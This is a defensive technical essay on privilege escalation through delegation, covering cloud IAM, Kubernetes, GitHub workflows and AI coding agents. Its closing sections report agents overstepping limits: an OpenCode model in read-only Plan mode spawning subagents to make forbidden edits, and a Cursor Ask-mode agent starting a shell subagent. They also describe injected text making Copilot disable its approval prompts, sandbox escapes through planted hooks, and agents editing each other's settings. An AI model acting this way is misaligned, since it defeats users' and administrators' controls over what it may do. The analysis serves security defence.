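The child can do anything in the account, while its parent could do very little directly. Unix's `passwd` also runs with far more permission than its caller, but the caller can't change what `passwd` does. In the cloud service, the user writes the child's code, so the user can do everything Role B can.

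A permission called `iam:PassRole`, part of AWS's Identity and Access Management (IAM) system, is meant to prevent this. When a user names a role in a request, the service that receives the request checks whether the user may pass that role. According to AWS, an administrator can limit the permission to approved roles, such as those whose names begin with a certain prefix, and can specify which services may receive them. SRA describes a further condition that limits a role to one particular function or other resource. In most cases, AWS advises against letting anyone pass every role.

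When a user passes a role to a service, AWS checks only whether an administrator has allowed the user to pass that role. It doesn't compare the role's permissions with the user's, so PassRole is not a privilege ceiling. In AWS's example, Alice has no access to the storage service S3, but she can pass a role that has access. The service that receives the role can then use S3 on her behalf. AWS leaves it to administrators to make sure the role has no more permissions than they want Alice to have.

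How much Alice gains depends on whose code runs under the role. In another AWS example, a user passes a role to the database service so that it can record performance measurements. AWS wrote the monitoring program, so the user gains little more than the ability to turn monitoring on. But an administrator who lets the same user pass a role to Lambda should assume that the user can do everything the role allows.

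The use of PassRole is harder to review than it should be. PassRole is a permission, not an operation that users call, so AWS's activity log has no entry for it. An auditor has to look at the entry for creating the function, which records the role. SRA adds that AWS doesn't publish a list of the operations that check PassRole, so developers have to work out for themselves which ones do.

### Permissions boundaries

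A user who can create roles doesn't have to find a powerful one to pass. As AWS's *Service roles for CloudFormation* warns, anyone who can create a role and attach any policy to it can escalate their own permissions. AWS's ceiling for this situation is the permissions boundary, a policy that sets the most a user or role can have without granting anything itself:

effective permissions = identity policy ∩ boundary

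The identity policy is the ordinary kind, which grants permissions to a user or role. In AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities*, a user called Shirley has a boundary that allows three services, and her only identity policy lets her create users. None of the three services includes creating users, so the boundary and the policy have no permissions in common, and Shirley can't do anything.

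The same guide shows how an administrator can make new identities carry a boundary. María wants Zhang to create accounts for new staff, but none of those accounts should be able to manage other users, read the company's logs or touch a certain virtual machine. The arrangement works as follows:

1. María writes a boundary with these limits.
2. She lets Zhang create users only if his request attaches that boundary to them.
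3. She denies him permission to edit the boundary or remove it from anyone, including himself.
4. Zhang creates an account for Nikhil but forgets the boundary, and AWS rejects the request. He adds the boundary and tries again, and this time it works.

Zhang also gives Nikhil a policy with full access to IAM, but the boundary still prevents Nikhil from creating users or changing his own policies.

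If B is the boundary, María has guaranteed that P(Nikhil) ⊆ B, at least for permissions that come from Nikhil's own policies, but not that P(Nikhil) ⊆ P(Zhang). Nikhil can read files in S3, which Zhang can't use at all. AWS acknowledges in a note that María is effectively trusting Zhang with access to S3. A fixed ceiling like this suits someone whose job is to grant permissions they don't need themselves. It would be a poor way to contain a program that might have been hijacked, unless the administrator chose B with that program in mind.

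In the guide, María's policy limits the identities that Zhang creates but still lets him act through existing ones. He can create access keys, the credentials that software uses to sign in as a user, for anyone except María. AWS explains this as a way for him to help people who can't sign in. But if the account has another administrator whose user has no boundary, Zhang can create a key for that user and act as an administrator.

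Permissions can also come from a policy attached to a resource. Suppose the policy on a stored password allows Nikhil to read it. His boundary doesn't mention stored passwords, which would normally mean no access, but AWS lets him read this one because the boundary doesn't explicitly deny it. For roles, a boundary does limit a grant that names the role, but not one that names a particular session of the role.

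### CloudFormation's service roles

A user gives CloudFormation a template, a text file that describes the servers, functions, roles and other resources an application needs. CloudFormation creates these resources together as a group called a stack.

By default, CloudFormation uses temporary credentials based on the user's own, so it can create only what the user's permissions allow. The user can instead pass it a service role, which may have fewer or more permissions than the user. AWS's *CloudFormation service role* describes an administrator who uses a weaker role so that CloudFormation can manage only virtual machines. A stronger role is useful because, according to AWS's *Configuring least-privilege permissions to use CloudFormation*, users then need permission only to manage stacks, and a company can require all changes to go through templates. Templates are easier to review than a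 series of manual changes.

AWS warns that a user who can't create roles may be able to pass CloudFormation a service role that can. Because the user controls the template, they could then have CloudFormation create a new administrator role. AWS recommends restricting which service roles each user may pass. In AWS's *Creating a permissions boundary*, developers can create stacks and roles whose names start with `app/`, but an added permissions boundary stops them from using those roles to escalate their permissions.

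CloudFormation also uses a stack's service role for every later operation on that stack, and users can replace the role but not remove it. Suppose an administrator creates a stack with a powerful service role, and a developer has permission to update the stack but not to pass roles. When the developer changes the template, CloudFormation makes the change with the administrator's chosen role, because the PassRole check happened only when the administrator created the stack. AWS warns that this can unintentionally escalate a user's permissions.

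### Google's build service

On Google Cloud, customers' builds sometimes ran under a powerful identity that nobody had chosen, unlike the powerful role in the CloudFormation example.

Cloud Functions is Google's equivalent of Lambda. When a user deployed a function, Google started another of its services, Cloud Build, to assemble the user's code and the packages it depended on. Cloud Build ran under its default service account. (A service account is an identity for programs, similar to an AWS role.) The user hadn't selected this account and might not have known that it existed. Tenable's *ConfusedFunction* (2024) showed that anyone who could create or update a function could take over the account:

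1. The attacker publishes a package containing a script that runs during installation.
2. The attacker lists the package as something the function needs, then deploys the function.
3. Cloud Build installs the package and runs the script.
4. The script requests the service account's access token from the metadata service, an internal address where programs on a cloud machine can get their credentials.
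5. The script sends the token to the attacker, who can then act as the service account.

The attacker needed permission only to deploy functions. The default account could also reach storage, stored software images and Cloud Build itself.

Google gave Cloud Build permissions to store and assemble functions, but users controlled part of its input. Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Privilege Escalation Vulnerability In Cloud Functions* therefore describes Cloud Build as a confused deputy. The case closely resembles the Tymshare compiler, whose licence customers could misuse because they controlled part of its input.

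Cloud Build was more dangerous in one respect, because it ran code supplied by the user on a machine where that code could get the token. Tymshare's customer could choose the name of an output file, but the compiler controlled its contents. Checking file names, or making Cloud Build choose correctly between its own authority and the user's, would not have helped once the attacker had the token. Hardy's approach suggests letting the step that runs the user's code read the source and save the result, but use nothing else.

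Between May and late June 2024, Google began letting users choose a service account for the build when they deployed a function. It also changed the default account for builds that users submitted directly to Cloud Build, required anyone setting up an automatic build to name an account, and let organisations set rules for which account Cloud Build used by default.

Google left existing accounts unchanged for compatibility, so customers had to replace them. Tenable also pointed out that even a custom account needs fairly broad permissions to deploy a function. The change lets a careful customer lower the ceiling but doesn't tie it to the permissions of the person deploying the function.

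The following year, Tenable found the same problem in Cloud Composer, a service for scheduling data-processing jobs (*ConfusedComposer*, 2025). Users can install extra Python packages in their Composer environment, the collection of resources that runs their jobs. Composer used Cloud Build to install these packages, again under the default Cloud Build account. An attacker with permission to update an environment could add a package whose installation script stole the account's token. Tenable thought that full control of the customer's project was then "well within reach".

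Google fixed the flaw by installing packages under the environment's own service account. That account may still have permissions the user lacks, but installing a package no longer uses a second identity with broader permissions. Composer 3 already worked this way. A Google spokesperson told SC Media that the company had seen no evidence of anyone exploiting the flaw.

### More Google cases from 2026

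Google's equivalent of PassRole is a permission called `iam.serviceAccounts.actAs`. It protects an account only if every service checks it. Eventarc, which carries messages between cloud services, did not check it. According to Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Eventarc PE to Service Agent with Pipelines*, a user could create a message pipeline that ran as any service account in the project. The user could then collect the account's token by pointing the pipeline at a server they controlled.

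The pipeline could also use Eventarc's service agent, an account that Google manages for the service. That agent had permission to get tokens for other service accounts, so an attacker who stole its token could gain access to all of them. Tenable reported the flaw in December 2025, and Google marked it as fixed in February 2026. Google now checks `actAs` when a user creates a pipeline, and pipelines can no longer get a token for the service agent.

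Checking `actAs` at that point works because the user has to name an account. Tenable's *GCP Apigee PE to Service Agent with API Proxy* describes a case where the user didn't name one. Apigee manages traffic to a company's APIs, and users can add short scripts to process requests. Those scripts could read the token of the service agent that ran them, and that agent had administrative access to other parts of the project. Google fixed the flaw in July 2026.

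A service agent can be a confused deputy even if its token never leaks. Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Cloud Monitoring PE to Cloud Run* describes a user who wasn't allowed to call certain private services but could set up a routine check that one was online. Google's monitoring agent, which had permission, would then make the call.

### Kubernetes' rule for granting roles

Kubernetes, a system for running programs across a group of machines called a cluster, comes much closer to a strict ceiling. A role is a list of permissions, and a binding gives that role to a user or program. Some roles apply to the whole cluster and others to a single namespace, a named division of the cluster.

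The basic rule in Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization* is that users can't create or edit a role unless they already have every permission in it:

P(role) ⊆ P(user)

Kubernetes takes scope into account when it compares permissions, so a user who can list secrets in one namespace can't create a role that lists them across the cluster. The same rule applies to bindings, so the user can't give someone a more powerful role that an administrator wrote earlier. Kubernetes enforces both rules in its API, even in clusters that use a different system to authorise ordinary operations.

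There are two deliberate exceptions. A user with the `escalate` permission can put any permission in a role, and a user with `bind` can grant the roles it covers without having those roles' permissions. In one of Kubernetes' examples, user-1 can grant the standard `admin`, `edit` and `view` roles in one namespace. This is useful for a team leader who manages access but doesn't need all of it. However, nothing in the example stops user-1 from granting themselves these roles, so an administrator should treat `bind` on a role as equivalent to the role itself.

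The first administrator of a cluster also has to get around the rule, because nobody has any permissions to pass on yet. Kubernetes solves this with a built-in group whose members can do anything.

### Starting a pod under someone else's account

The rule limits what users can grant, but a user who can start programs may be able to gain permissions without a grant. Kubernetes runs programs in groups of one or more, called pods, and every pod runs under a service account. The user who creates a pod can choose any service account in the same namespace. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* states that permission to create pods in a namespace implicitly gives a user the access of every service account there.

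Suppose Priya has the standard `edit` role in a namespace called `shop`. The company's backup program runs in the same namespace, under a service account that can read secrets throughout the cluster. The `edit` role doesn't let Priya view roles or create one with that permission. But she can create a pod that runs under the backup program's account, and her code in that pod can then read every secret in the cluster. Kubernetes checks whether she may create pods in `shop`, but not whether she has the permissions of the account she chose for the pod.

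Letting Priya create only Deployments or other resources that manage pods wouldn't help, because those resources start pods for her. Kubernetes also has standards that prevent a pod from taking over the machine it runs on, but they don't control which service account the pod uses. Administrators can stop Kubernetes from automatically putting an account's credentials into pods, but Priya can override this in the settings she writes for her pod.

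Kubernetes gives ordinary service accounts almost no permissions by default, so the gap matters only if an administrator has granted a service account in Priya's namespace a permission that she lacks. The documentation recommends putting programs that need different levels of trust in different namespaces and says that boundaries within a namespace "should be considered weak". In this case, moving the backup program to a namespace where Priya can't create pods would be enough, although it would mean more namespaces to manage.

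### Why limiting grants isn't enough

Priya's pod, the developer's stack update and Google's installation scripts all get round a ceiling on granting permissions without breaking it. No one creates a role or adds a permission to an existing one. The user only gets their own code, or their own template, to run under an identity that already has the permissions. If s₁ to sₙ are all the identities under which a user can run code of their choice, then

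authority(user) ⊇ P(user) ∪ P(s₁) ∪ … ∪ P(sₙ)

A rule about grants leaves the sets P(s₁) to P(sₙ) untouched, however strictly the system enforces it.

On AWS, the user may not have to start anything new. Datadog Security Labs' *Introducing Pathfinding.cloud* (2025) catalogues 65 combinations of permissions that users can exploit to gain more access, and separates those that pass a role to a new resource from those that change a resource that already has a role. In the second group, for example, someone with permission to update a Lambda function's code can replace it with their own, which then runs under the function's existing role. This doesn't require PassRole, because the user isn't passing a role.

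Such an attack works only if a function with a useful role exists and something invokes it after the change, so an auditor can't tell from a list of permissions alone whether the attack will succeed. Automated tools also miss many of these combinations. The open-source tools that Datadog examined failed to detect 27 of the 65.

The table shows what each system checks in the cases above. The permissions in the last column can exceed the user's own in every row except the one about creating a Kubernetes role.

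| What the user does | What the system checks | Whose permissions apply |
|---|---|---|
| Creates a Lambda function with a role | Permission to create functions, and PassRole for that role | The role's |
| Replaces the code of an existing Lambda function | Permission to update the function | The existing role's |
| Updates a CloudFormation stack that has a service role | Permission to update the stack | The service role's |
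| Deployed a Google function before the 2024 changes | Permission to create or update functions | The default Cloud Build account's, during the build |
| Creates a Kubernetes role | That the user has every permission in it, or `escalate` | At most the user's, without `escalate` |
| Creates a Kubernetes pod | Permission to create pods in the namespace | Those of any service account there |

Providers don't always regard this as a flaw. *Double Agent* (Shparaga and Hasson, 2026) describes two cases in Vertex AI, Google's platform for building AI systems. In the first, a user who could update a deployed AI agent added malicious code to one of its tools. When the AI agent used the tool, the code obtained the token of the attached service agent, which could read all chat sessions, the AI agent's stored memories and files in the project's storage. In the second, a user with the read-only Viewer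 role could open a command line with root permissions on the main machine of a computing cluster and get a service agent's token there.

Google replied that both services were "working as intended". That is defensible in the first case, if Google means permission to update an agent to include everything the agent can do, but much harder to defend for a role called Viewer. The size of the problem also depends on what the attached account can do. Unit 42, the research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that the service agent attached to its test agent on Vertex AI had excessive permissions by default.

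A service could close the gap by checking the user's right to an identity whenever the user changes the code that runs under it, as well as when the user first attaches it. A developer correcting a typing error in a Lambda function would then need permission to use the function's role. The developer can already do everything the role allows by changing the code, so the check would only make this visible to administrators, even if it seems excessive for a small edit. The check wouldn't cover changes made outside the service, such as a new version of a package that the function installs.

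Until services do this, administrators can give each program a separate identity with only the permissions it needs, and count anyone who can change the program as having those permissions too. Many companies also move the power to deploy from individual developers to an automated workflow. They then have to count anyone who can edit the workflow's files as having the workflow's permissions.

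## Files written by one program and run by another

In the indirect creation route, a program that may only write files writes one that a more privileged program later treats as instructions. For example, someone can edit a deployment workflow's file without starting the workflow or any other program, and a service with broader permissions runs the file later.

Suppose an AI agent may write files in Alice's project folder and do nothing else. The folder contains a script that Alice's editor runs whenever she opens the project. The agent changes the script one evening, and Alice opens the project the next morning. The permissions are

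P(agent) = {write to the project folder}

P(script) = P(Alice)

A privilege ceiling doesn't prevent this because the script's parent process is Alice's editor, which has all her permissions. The agent finished hours earlier without starting any other program, and nobody granted it a permission. Thompson's altered compiler put a backdoor into `login` in much the same way.

The file doesn't have to contain program code. A settings file can name a program for an editor to start, or turn off a prompt that would have stopped the agent. Plain English can also work if a language model reads it, but its effect is more limited. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, explains that instructions in a project's CLAUDE.md file influence what the agent tries to do, but not what the software allows it to do. Permission settings do change what the software allows.

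### GitHub's rules for workflows

GitHub stores the files and history of software projects in repositories. Its automation service, GitHub Actions, runs workflows. A workflow is a text file in the repository's `.github/workflows` folder that lists commands to run in response to events, such as a developer uploading a change. Each job in a workflow gets a new access token, which expires when the job ends (GitHub, 2021). A workflow can also use the repository's secrets, which are stored passwords and keys for tasks such as publishing a release.

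When one workflow calls another, GitHub applies a strict ceiling to the token:

P(called workflow) ⊆ P(calling workflow)

A called workflow can lower the permissions it receives but can't raise them. In the example from GitHub's *Reusable workflows*, workflow A calls B, which calls C. If A's token can only read packages, neither B nor C can have a token that writes them. Developers can connect up to ten levels of workflows, and the rule applies at every level.

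This ceiling covers only calls between workflows. A program whose token lets it write code could instead add a workflow file, which GitHub would later run with a new token. GitHub doesn't compare that token with the one the program used to upload the file.

GitHub therefore requires a separate permission, called `workflow`, to add or change workflow files. A program without it can still update the rest of a repository. GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps* explains that a workflow file can expose a token that "may have a different set of scopes", meaning different permissions. GitHub (2020) announced a matching permission for GitHub Apps, another kind of outside program that can act on repositories.

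The one exception is that a program can save a workflow file without the permission if a file with the same path and contents already exists on another branch (a separate line of changes) in the repository. This lets programs copy ordinary work between branches, and it is reasonably safe as long as whoever first added the file had permission to do so.

In *Workflows vs actions*, a 2021 thread on GitHub's forum, a developer wanted a workflow that would propose updates to other workflows. GitHub refused the change because the workflow's token lacked the `workflows` permission, and then rejected the developer's attempt to request that permission in the workflow file. Apparently, a workflow's own token couldn't have the permission at all. This restriction prevents a workflow from using its token to write a more powerful successor, but developers who want to automate such updates have to supply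 another credential.

GitHub has also reduced the default permissions of workflow tokens, which used to include read and write access unless somebody changed the settings. GitHub (2023) made read-only the default for new organisations but did not change it for existing ones. This limits the damage from a badly written workflow, but is much less useful against somebody who can edit workflow files, because the file itself can specify its token's permissions.

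### The Shai-Hulud worm

In September 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud used workflow files to steal secrets. It spread through npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. When a developer installed an infected package, a script ran with the developer's permissions and searched the machine for credentials. If it found a token for publishing to npm, the worm added itself to the developer's packages and published new versions.

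If the worm found a GitHub token, it could also use the indirect route. According to Wiz (2025), a cloud security company, it added a workflow to every repository the token could reach, and the workflow sent that repository's secrets to the attackers. GitHub lets developers store and replace secrets but not read them back, so the stolen token could not simply have downloaded them. The permissions were roughly

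P(stolen token) = {write code, write workflow files}

P(added workflow) ⊇ {use the repository's secrets}

This step required the permission GitHub had created to guard workflow files. Safety's *"Shai-Hulud" NPM attack runs malicious GitHub Action* (2025) examined the worm's script, which stopped unless the token had both `repo`, which covers ordinary access to repositories, and `workflow`. The security company Trend Micro also found that the worm checked a token's permissions before adding files. So GitHub's check protected developers whose tokens lacked the `workflow` permission, at least from this step. But developers who maintain workflows from their own machines need that permission, and any program they run there may be able to find the token.

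Estimates of the worm's scale differ partly because people counted different things. *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, reported more than 500 infected packages. A week earlier, Paul McCarty, head of research at Safety, had counted 187, along with 35 affected GitHub users. One of those users had access to 528 private company repositories, most of which became public. Trend Micro had not detected the worm on its customers' systems.

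The number of GitHub users is small compared with the number of packages, but it better shows how far the workflow step got. McCarty also found that the web address receiving the secrets had apparently stopped accepting data because the attackers had used up a free account's quota. That probably protected some victims' secrets, although the worm also published stolen credentials in public repositories.

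GitHub removed more than 500 infected packages from npm and blocked uploads that matched the worm. *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (GitHub, 2025) outlined plans to limit certain publishing tokens to seven days and encouraged developers to adopt trusted publishing, in which npm accepts releases from an approved workflow without a stored token. CISA told organisations to replace all developer credentials and use package versions from before 16 September.

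Removing the packages did not remove workflow files the worm had already added. McCarty reported that these files and cached copies of packages kept causing harm after the infected versions were removed, and that people were still being compromised 17 hours after the packages appeared.

A second wave followed in November. Unit 42 (2025) counted more than 25,000 malicious repositories across about 350 users. This version also tried to add a workflow file that connected the developer's infected machine to GitHub Actions. The attackers could then run commands on that machine by opening discussions on GitHub. These commands would run outside any limits that GitHub puts on the machines it provides.

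### A route through a cache

Protecting workflow files doesn't protect everything that a workflow runs. In a later wave in 2026, attackers reached the release workflow of TanStack, a set of JavaScript libraries, without using a stolen credential or editing a workflow file. The security company Akamai traced the attack to a workflow that started when an outsider proposed a change. That workflow could write to the repository's cache, which stores files so later jobs don't have to download or build them again. Eight hours later, a maintainer accepted an unrelated change, and the normal release workflow loaded the altered cache.

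| Stage | Who controlled the content | What the workflow could do |
|---|---|---|
| Testing an outsider's proposal | The outsider | Write to the shared cache |
| Releasing a new version | The maintainers, apart from the altered cache | Publish packages to npm |

The maintainer had permission to start the release, and the release workflow had permission to publish. Both permission checks were correct, but the outsider's code now ran inside the release workflow.

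The attackers took tokens from that workflow's memory and exchanged them for permission to publish on npm. Trusted publishing couldn't prevent this because it lets any code running in the approved workflow publish, although it does remove the long-lived token that Shai-Hulud would have stolen.

In June 2026, GitHub made the cache read-only for workflows started by less trusted events (GitHub, 2026). It also changed its standard tool for fetching code, which no longer fetches an outsider's code in the most commonly exploited situations unless the project explicitly allows it.

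### Coding agents that edit settings

AI coding agents have to write files in the project folder, where the programs that control them often keep their settings. A security flaw publicly catalogued as CVE-2025-53773 affected GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that works inside editors such as Visual Studio Code. Its agent could edit project files without asking but normally needed the user's approval to run a command. The editor read some of its settings from the project folder, including an experimental one that turned off those approvals.

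Malicious text that the agent read could therefore lead it to change that setting. The editor would apply the new setting immediately, and the agent could then run commands with the user's permissions. The more privileged program was the editor, which was supposed to enforce the limit. Microsoft fixed the flaw in August 2025.

CVE-2026-25725 was a flaw in Claude Code's sandbox on Linux. Commands in the sandbox could write to the project folder, but Claude Code made its own settings files read-only. However, if the shared settings file, `.claude/settings.json`, didn't exist when the sandbox started, there was nothing to make read-only, so a command in the sandbox could create the file.

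The new file could contain a hook, a command that Claude Code runs automatically at certain times, such as the start of a session. Hooks ran outside the sandbox, so the command would run with the user's permissions the next time the user started Claude Code. The original protection covered the right path but worked only if the file already existed. Anthropic fixed this in version 2.1.2.

Agents can also edit each other's settings. *Control the Chain, Secure the System* (Kolhe, 2026) summarises a September 2025 report by security researcher Johann Rehberger about developers who use several agents in the same project. A hijacked Copilot agent could change `.mcp.json`, which lists the outside tools Claude Code starts. Claude Code would run the attacker's code the next time the developer used it, and could then change Copilot's settings.

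Kolhe presents this as a failure of delegation, where one agent passes work and permissions to another, and recommends credentials that agents can only narrow. Such credentials wouldn't stop it, because Copilot doesn't delegate anything to Claude Code. The two agents may never communicate except through a file. A rule that caps each subagent at its parent's permissions would fail for the same reason.

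It is also harder to say who should fix this. Microsoft could stop Copilot from editing its own settings, and Anthropic could do the same for Claude Code, but neither change would stop one tool from editing the other's files. Either Copilot's developers need to know which files Claude Code treats as instructions, or Claude Code has to ask the user before it acts on a changed file.

### Protecting particular files

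The simplest remedy is a list of protected paths, which an agent can't change without extra approval even if it may edit everything around them. Claude Code's list includes `.git` and `.claude`. The `.git` folder can contain scripts that the version-control program Git runs automatically, so an agent that could edit them could choose commands for the developer to run later.

According to Anthropic, Claude Code's normal mode also asks the user before running a command that changes to another directory and then uses Git there, because Git might execute that directory's scripts. This protects the user even if another program wrote the scripts.

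A path check has to apply to every way of writing a file. Claude Code's editing rules cover its built-in file tools and the shell commands it recognises, but not a Python script that opens the file itself. Anthropic recommends a sandbox for that, because the operating system then applies the limit to every process. A write can also reach a protected path through a linked directory with a different name. In that case Claude Code asks the user, even in a mode where a classifier (a model that reviews actions) would normally decide.

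The list is also never complete, which was Hardy's objection to protecting the billing file by name. Somebody has to update it whenever a developer installs an editor extension or another agent with its own settings. Some files can't sensibly go on the list. In a JavaScript project, `npm test` runs a command written in `package.json`, which also lists the packages the project uses. An agent that couldn't edit that file without asking would interrupt the developer each time it added a package.

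Protecting a few settings folders causes little inconvenience when an agent mainly edits program code. It causes more for people who use an agent to maintain workflows or Git scripts, and they may start approving repeated prompts without reading them. Claude Code has a mode that skips prompts, including those for protected paths, but Anthropic says to use it only in an isolated environment such as a virtual machine.

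Read-only settings apply the same idea more firmly. A company can put Claude Code's most important rules in managed settings, which users and projects can't override, and can use them to disable the mode that skips prompts. Claude Code also gives rules that forbid something priority over rules that allow it, so an agent that added a permission to a project file still couldn't cancel a prohibition in managed settings.

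Developers may need an administrator to approve a new tool, and a command that switches branches can fail if the branches contain different versions of a read-only file. Saving approvals is less of a problem. When a user chooses "don't ask again" for a command, Claude Code can write the new rule from outside the sandbox, so the agent's own commands don't need access to the settings file.

### Reviewing a file before it takes effect

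Another remedy lets the program write anything but keeps the result inactive until a person approves it. Developers already do this when they review a proposed code change before merging it into the main branch. After Shai-Hulud, CISA recommended turning on GitHub's branch protection rules.

Those rules would not have stopped the worm's workflow step if they covered only the main branch. The worm put the workflow file on a new branch it had created, and GitHub can run a workflow from a branch that nobody has reviewed. Someone has to review the file before its first run, which can happen before the file reaches the main branch.

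npm's staged publishing puts the review in a better place. A workflow can upload a new version, but the version doesn't become available until an owner approves it with a second form of authentication. In the TanStack case, the attackers' code could have uploaded the infected packages but not released them on its own. GitHub introduced this as an option in May 2026, having described it in GitHub's *Strengthening supply chain security* (2025) as a feature that the community had requested for years.

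The obvious drawback is that a project can no longer publish a release in the middle of the night without someone to approve it. Reviewers can also judge only what they can see, and GitHub warned in the same article that a published package can differ from the source code people read, because a build step may add something.

Two other changes keep code inactive or delay it without requiring anyone to inspect all of it. Version 12 of npm runs install scripts only if the developer approves them, which removes the step that the first Shai-Hulud worm used to start running. GitHub acknowledges that several popular packages rely on these scripts, so their users have extra work. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing package updates, now waits three days after a new version is released before proposing it. This delays ordinary bug fixes, but security updates still come immediately.

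### Running the file under its writer's limits

The remaining approach is to record who wrote a file and restrict the program that results:

P(run) ⊆ P(writer) ∩ P(runner)

The program has only the permissions that both its writer and its runner have. This resembles .NET's treatment of code built at run time, except that the system has to keep a record of the writer after the file is saved. If Alice's editor followed this rule, the agent's script would still start when she opened the project, but it could write only to the project folder.

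GitHub has long used a simple privilege ceiling for proposals from forks, which are copies of a repository that outsiders can edit. By 2021, the token for testing such a proposal was always read-only, even if a maintainer's own change would have received one with write permission. Maintainers can still test the outsider's code, but the code can't use that token to change the project.

Some tests need more access than that, such as a password to test a proposal against a real database, or write permission to post the results on the proposal's page. Maintainers can use a different trigger that runs with the main repository's permissions, and many projects have ended up running outsiders' code with access to something valuable this way. GitHub's 2026 changes make that mistake harder, but projects still have to split the work into an untrusted test and a separate job that handles its results.

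The rule is harder to apply to ordinary files. A source file may contain lines from five people and two agents, and operating systems usually record its owner but not everyone who changed it. Even with a perfect record, the permissions those writers all share might be too few to run the program. If the altered cache had subjected the TanStack release to the outsider's limits, the release could not have published anything. That would have stopped the attack, but the maintainers might have had trouble finding out why the release failed.

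A practical approximation is to put the agent and everything that runs its files inside the same sandbox. GitHub recommends developing in a virtual machine, a container or Codespaces, its online development service. If the agent changes `package.json` and the developer then runs `npm test` in the same container, the test has no access to the rest of the developer's computer. The developer has to set up the container, keep its tools up to date and run the tests there every time. Running them once in an ordinary terminal would give the agent's code the developer's full permissions.

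The sandbox also has to contain few credentials. In its list of token permissions, GitHub warns that Codespaces, like workflow files, can expose a token with different permissions. Shai-Hulud could still have reached the repositories' secrets from a container holding a token that can change workflows.

The table applies these remedies to the earlier cases. The second column includes both protected paths and read-only settings.

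| Case | Protecting the file | Review before it takes effect | Running it under the writer's limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shai-Hulud's workflow files | No help once the stolen token had `workflow` permission | Works if it covers every branch | Workflow runs without the secrets |
| TanStack's cache | Works, and GitHub now does this | Impractical, since people don't read caches | Release can't publish |
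| Copilot's approval setting | Works | Works if the user understands the setting | Agent's edits can't turn off its own limits |
| Claude Code's missing settings file | Works if it covers files that don't exist yet | Works if Claude Code shows the new hook first | Hook runs inside the sandbox |
| Copilot editing Claude Code's tool list | Works only if Copilot protects Claude Code's files | Works if Claude Code shows the change first | New tool runs with Copilot's permissions |

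Running a file under the limits of the program that wrote it would cover every case, but a finished program can't stay under those limits forever. An agent that isn't allowed to publish packages can still write code for one, and someone eventually has to release it. For most projects, it makes sense to run the agent's work in its sandbox during development and review the work when it leaves. Settings and workflow files need protection earlier because they can take effect before that review.

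## AI agents that start other agents: OpenClaw, Claude Code and Codex

An agent starts a subagent itself and tells it what to do, so it doesn't need to leave the subagent a file. A coding agent asked to fix a bug might start one subagent to find the relevant code and another to run the tests, then use their reports to write the fix. Anthropic recommends subagents for side tasks that would otherwise fill the main conversation with search results or logs that nobody needs again.

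### What a subagent receives

The parent asks for a child, but the harness that runs both agents determines what the child may do:

1. The parent's model calls a tool for starting agents. It chooses a type of subagent and describes the task in ordinary language.
2. The harness finds the definition of that type, often a short file of instructions and settings.
3. The harness combines those settings with the parent's and starts the child.
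4. The child works in its own conversation, and the harness passes its final report to the parent.

A ceiling has to apply at step 3, where the harness has tools, an approval mode and a sandbox to compare. Tools are the operations the harness offers to the model, such as editing a file or running a shell command. Some come from tool servers, separate programs that add access to a database or a browser, for example. The approval mode determines which actions go ahead without the user's approval. The sandbox limits what running commands can reach.

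An agent can carry out an action only if it has a suitable tool, the approval mode allows the action and the sandbox doesn't block it. A harness that compares only one of these between parent and child can miss a child that has more permissions than its parent. For example, if both agents run in the same sandbox but only the child has a shell, the child can do more.

The child may also receive some of the parent's memory, meaning the conversation so far and any saved notes. This memory can contain a password or planted instructions, but a privilege ceiling doesn't limit it because memory isn't a permission.

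### Read-only parents whose children could edit

At the end of 2025, the editing ban in OpenCode's Plan mode applied only to the main agent. That agent could start a general-purpose subagent. OpenCode gave the subagent its own default permissions without passing on the main agent's restrictions, so the subagent could make the edits that Plan mode forbids.

This needed no planted text. In one session, the model wrote in its reasoning that it couldn't edit files in Plan mode but could launch subagents that could. The user who recorded the session had encouraged the model to try this, but had first seen the behaviour by accident. OpenCode later combined some of the parent's permissions with the child's own, but a subagent started from Plan mode could still edit files.

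A user of the code editor Cursor described something similar in a forum post, *Ask mode uses a subagent to bypass restrictions of Ask mode*. Ask mode is read-only, but according to this one account, the agent started a subagent with a shell to run queries on a local database. The user stopped it by hand.

The designers removed the editing tools from a read-only agent but left the tool for starting helpers, an easy mistake because that tool doesn't edit anything itself. Removing it too would be safe but inconvenient, since a planning agent has good reasons to start helpers that search the code. The harness can keep the tool if it applies the parent's ban on editing to every helper.

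### OpenClaw: the same ceiling, one route at a time

OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that users can talk to through chat services such as Discord. *When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) describes it as the most starred open-source personal agent on GitHub. One installation can contain several agents with different settings, and an agent can start a child under another agent's settings if the user allows it.

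Suppose a user runs two agents, `reader`, which is sandboxed because it handles messages from strangers, and `builder`, which is not sandboxed because it installs software. If a stranger's message took over `reader`, the sandbox should contain the damage. But in OpenClaw up to version 2026.2.26, `reader` could start a child under `builder`'s settings, and the child ran outside the sandbox. OSV's *CVE-2026-32048* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes this as a failure to enforce sandbox inheritance. The flaw closely resembles the AWS case in which a user passes a powerful role to a new function.

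Since version 2026.3.1, OpenClaw has refused to let a sandboxed parent start a child without a sandbox. According to GCVE's *GHSA-P7GR-F84W-HQG5* (2026), which reproduces GitHub's advisory, the flaw affected only installations that mix sandboxed and unsandboxed agents and let one start another. The check compares only whether each agent has a sandbox, so it doesn't stop a child from having more tools than its parent.

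The security company VulnCheck and GitHub rated this flaw's severity quite differently, though both used CVSS, a standard method that scores flaws from 0 to 10. VulnCheck gave it 7.7, which counts as high, assuming that an attacker would need some existing access and the right conditions but could then read, change or disable almost anything. GitHub rated it moderate, assuming that the attack is easy but allows only limited changes and reveals no data. VulnCheck's assumption about damage seems more realistic for an unsandboxed child with a shell, since that child can read the user's files. GitHub's would fit an installation whose unsandboxed agent has very few tools.

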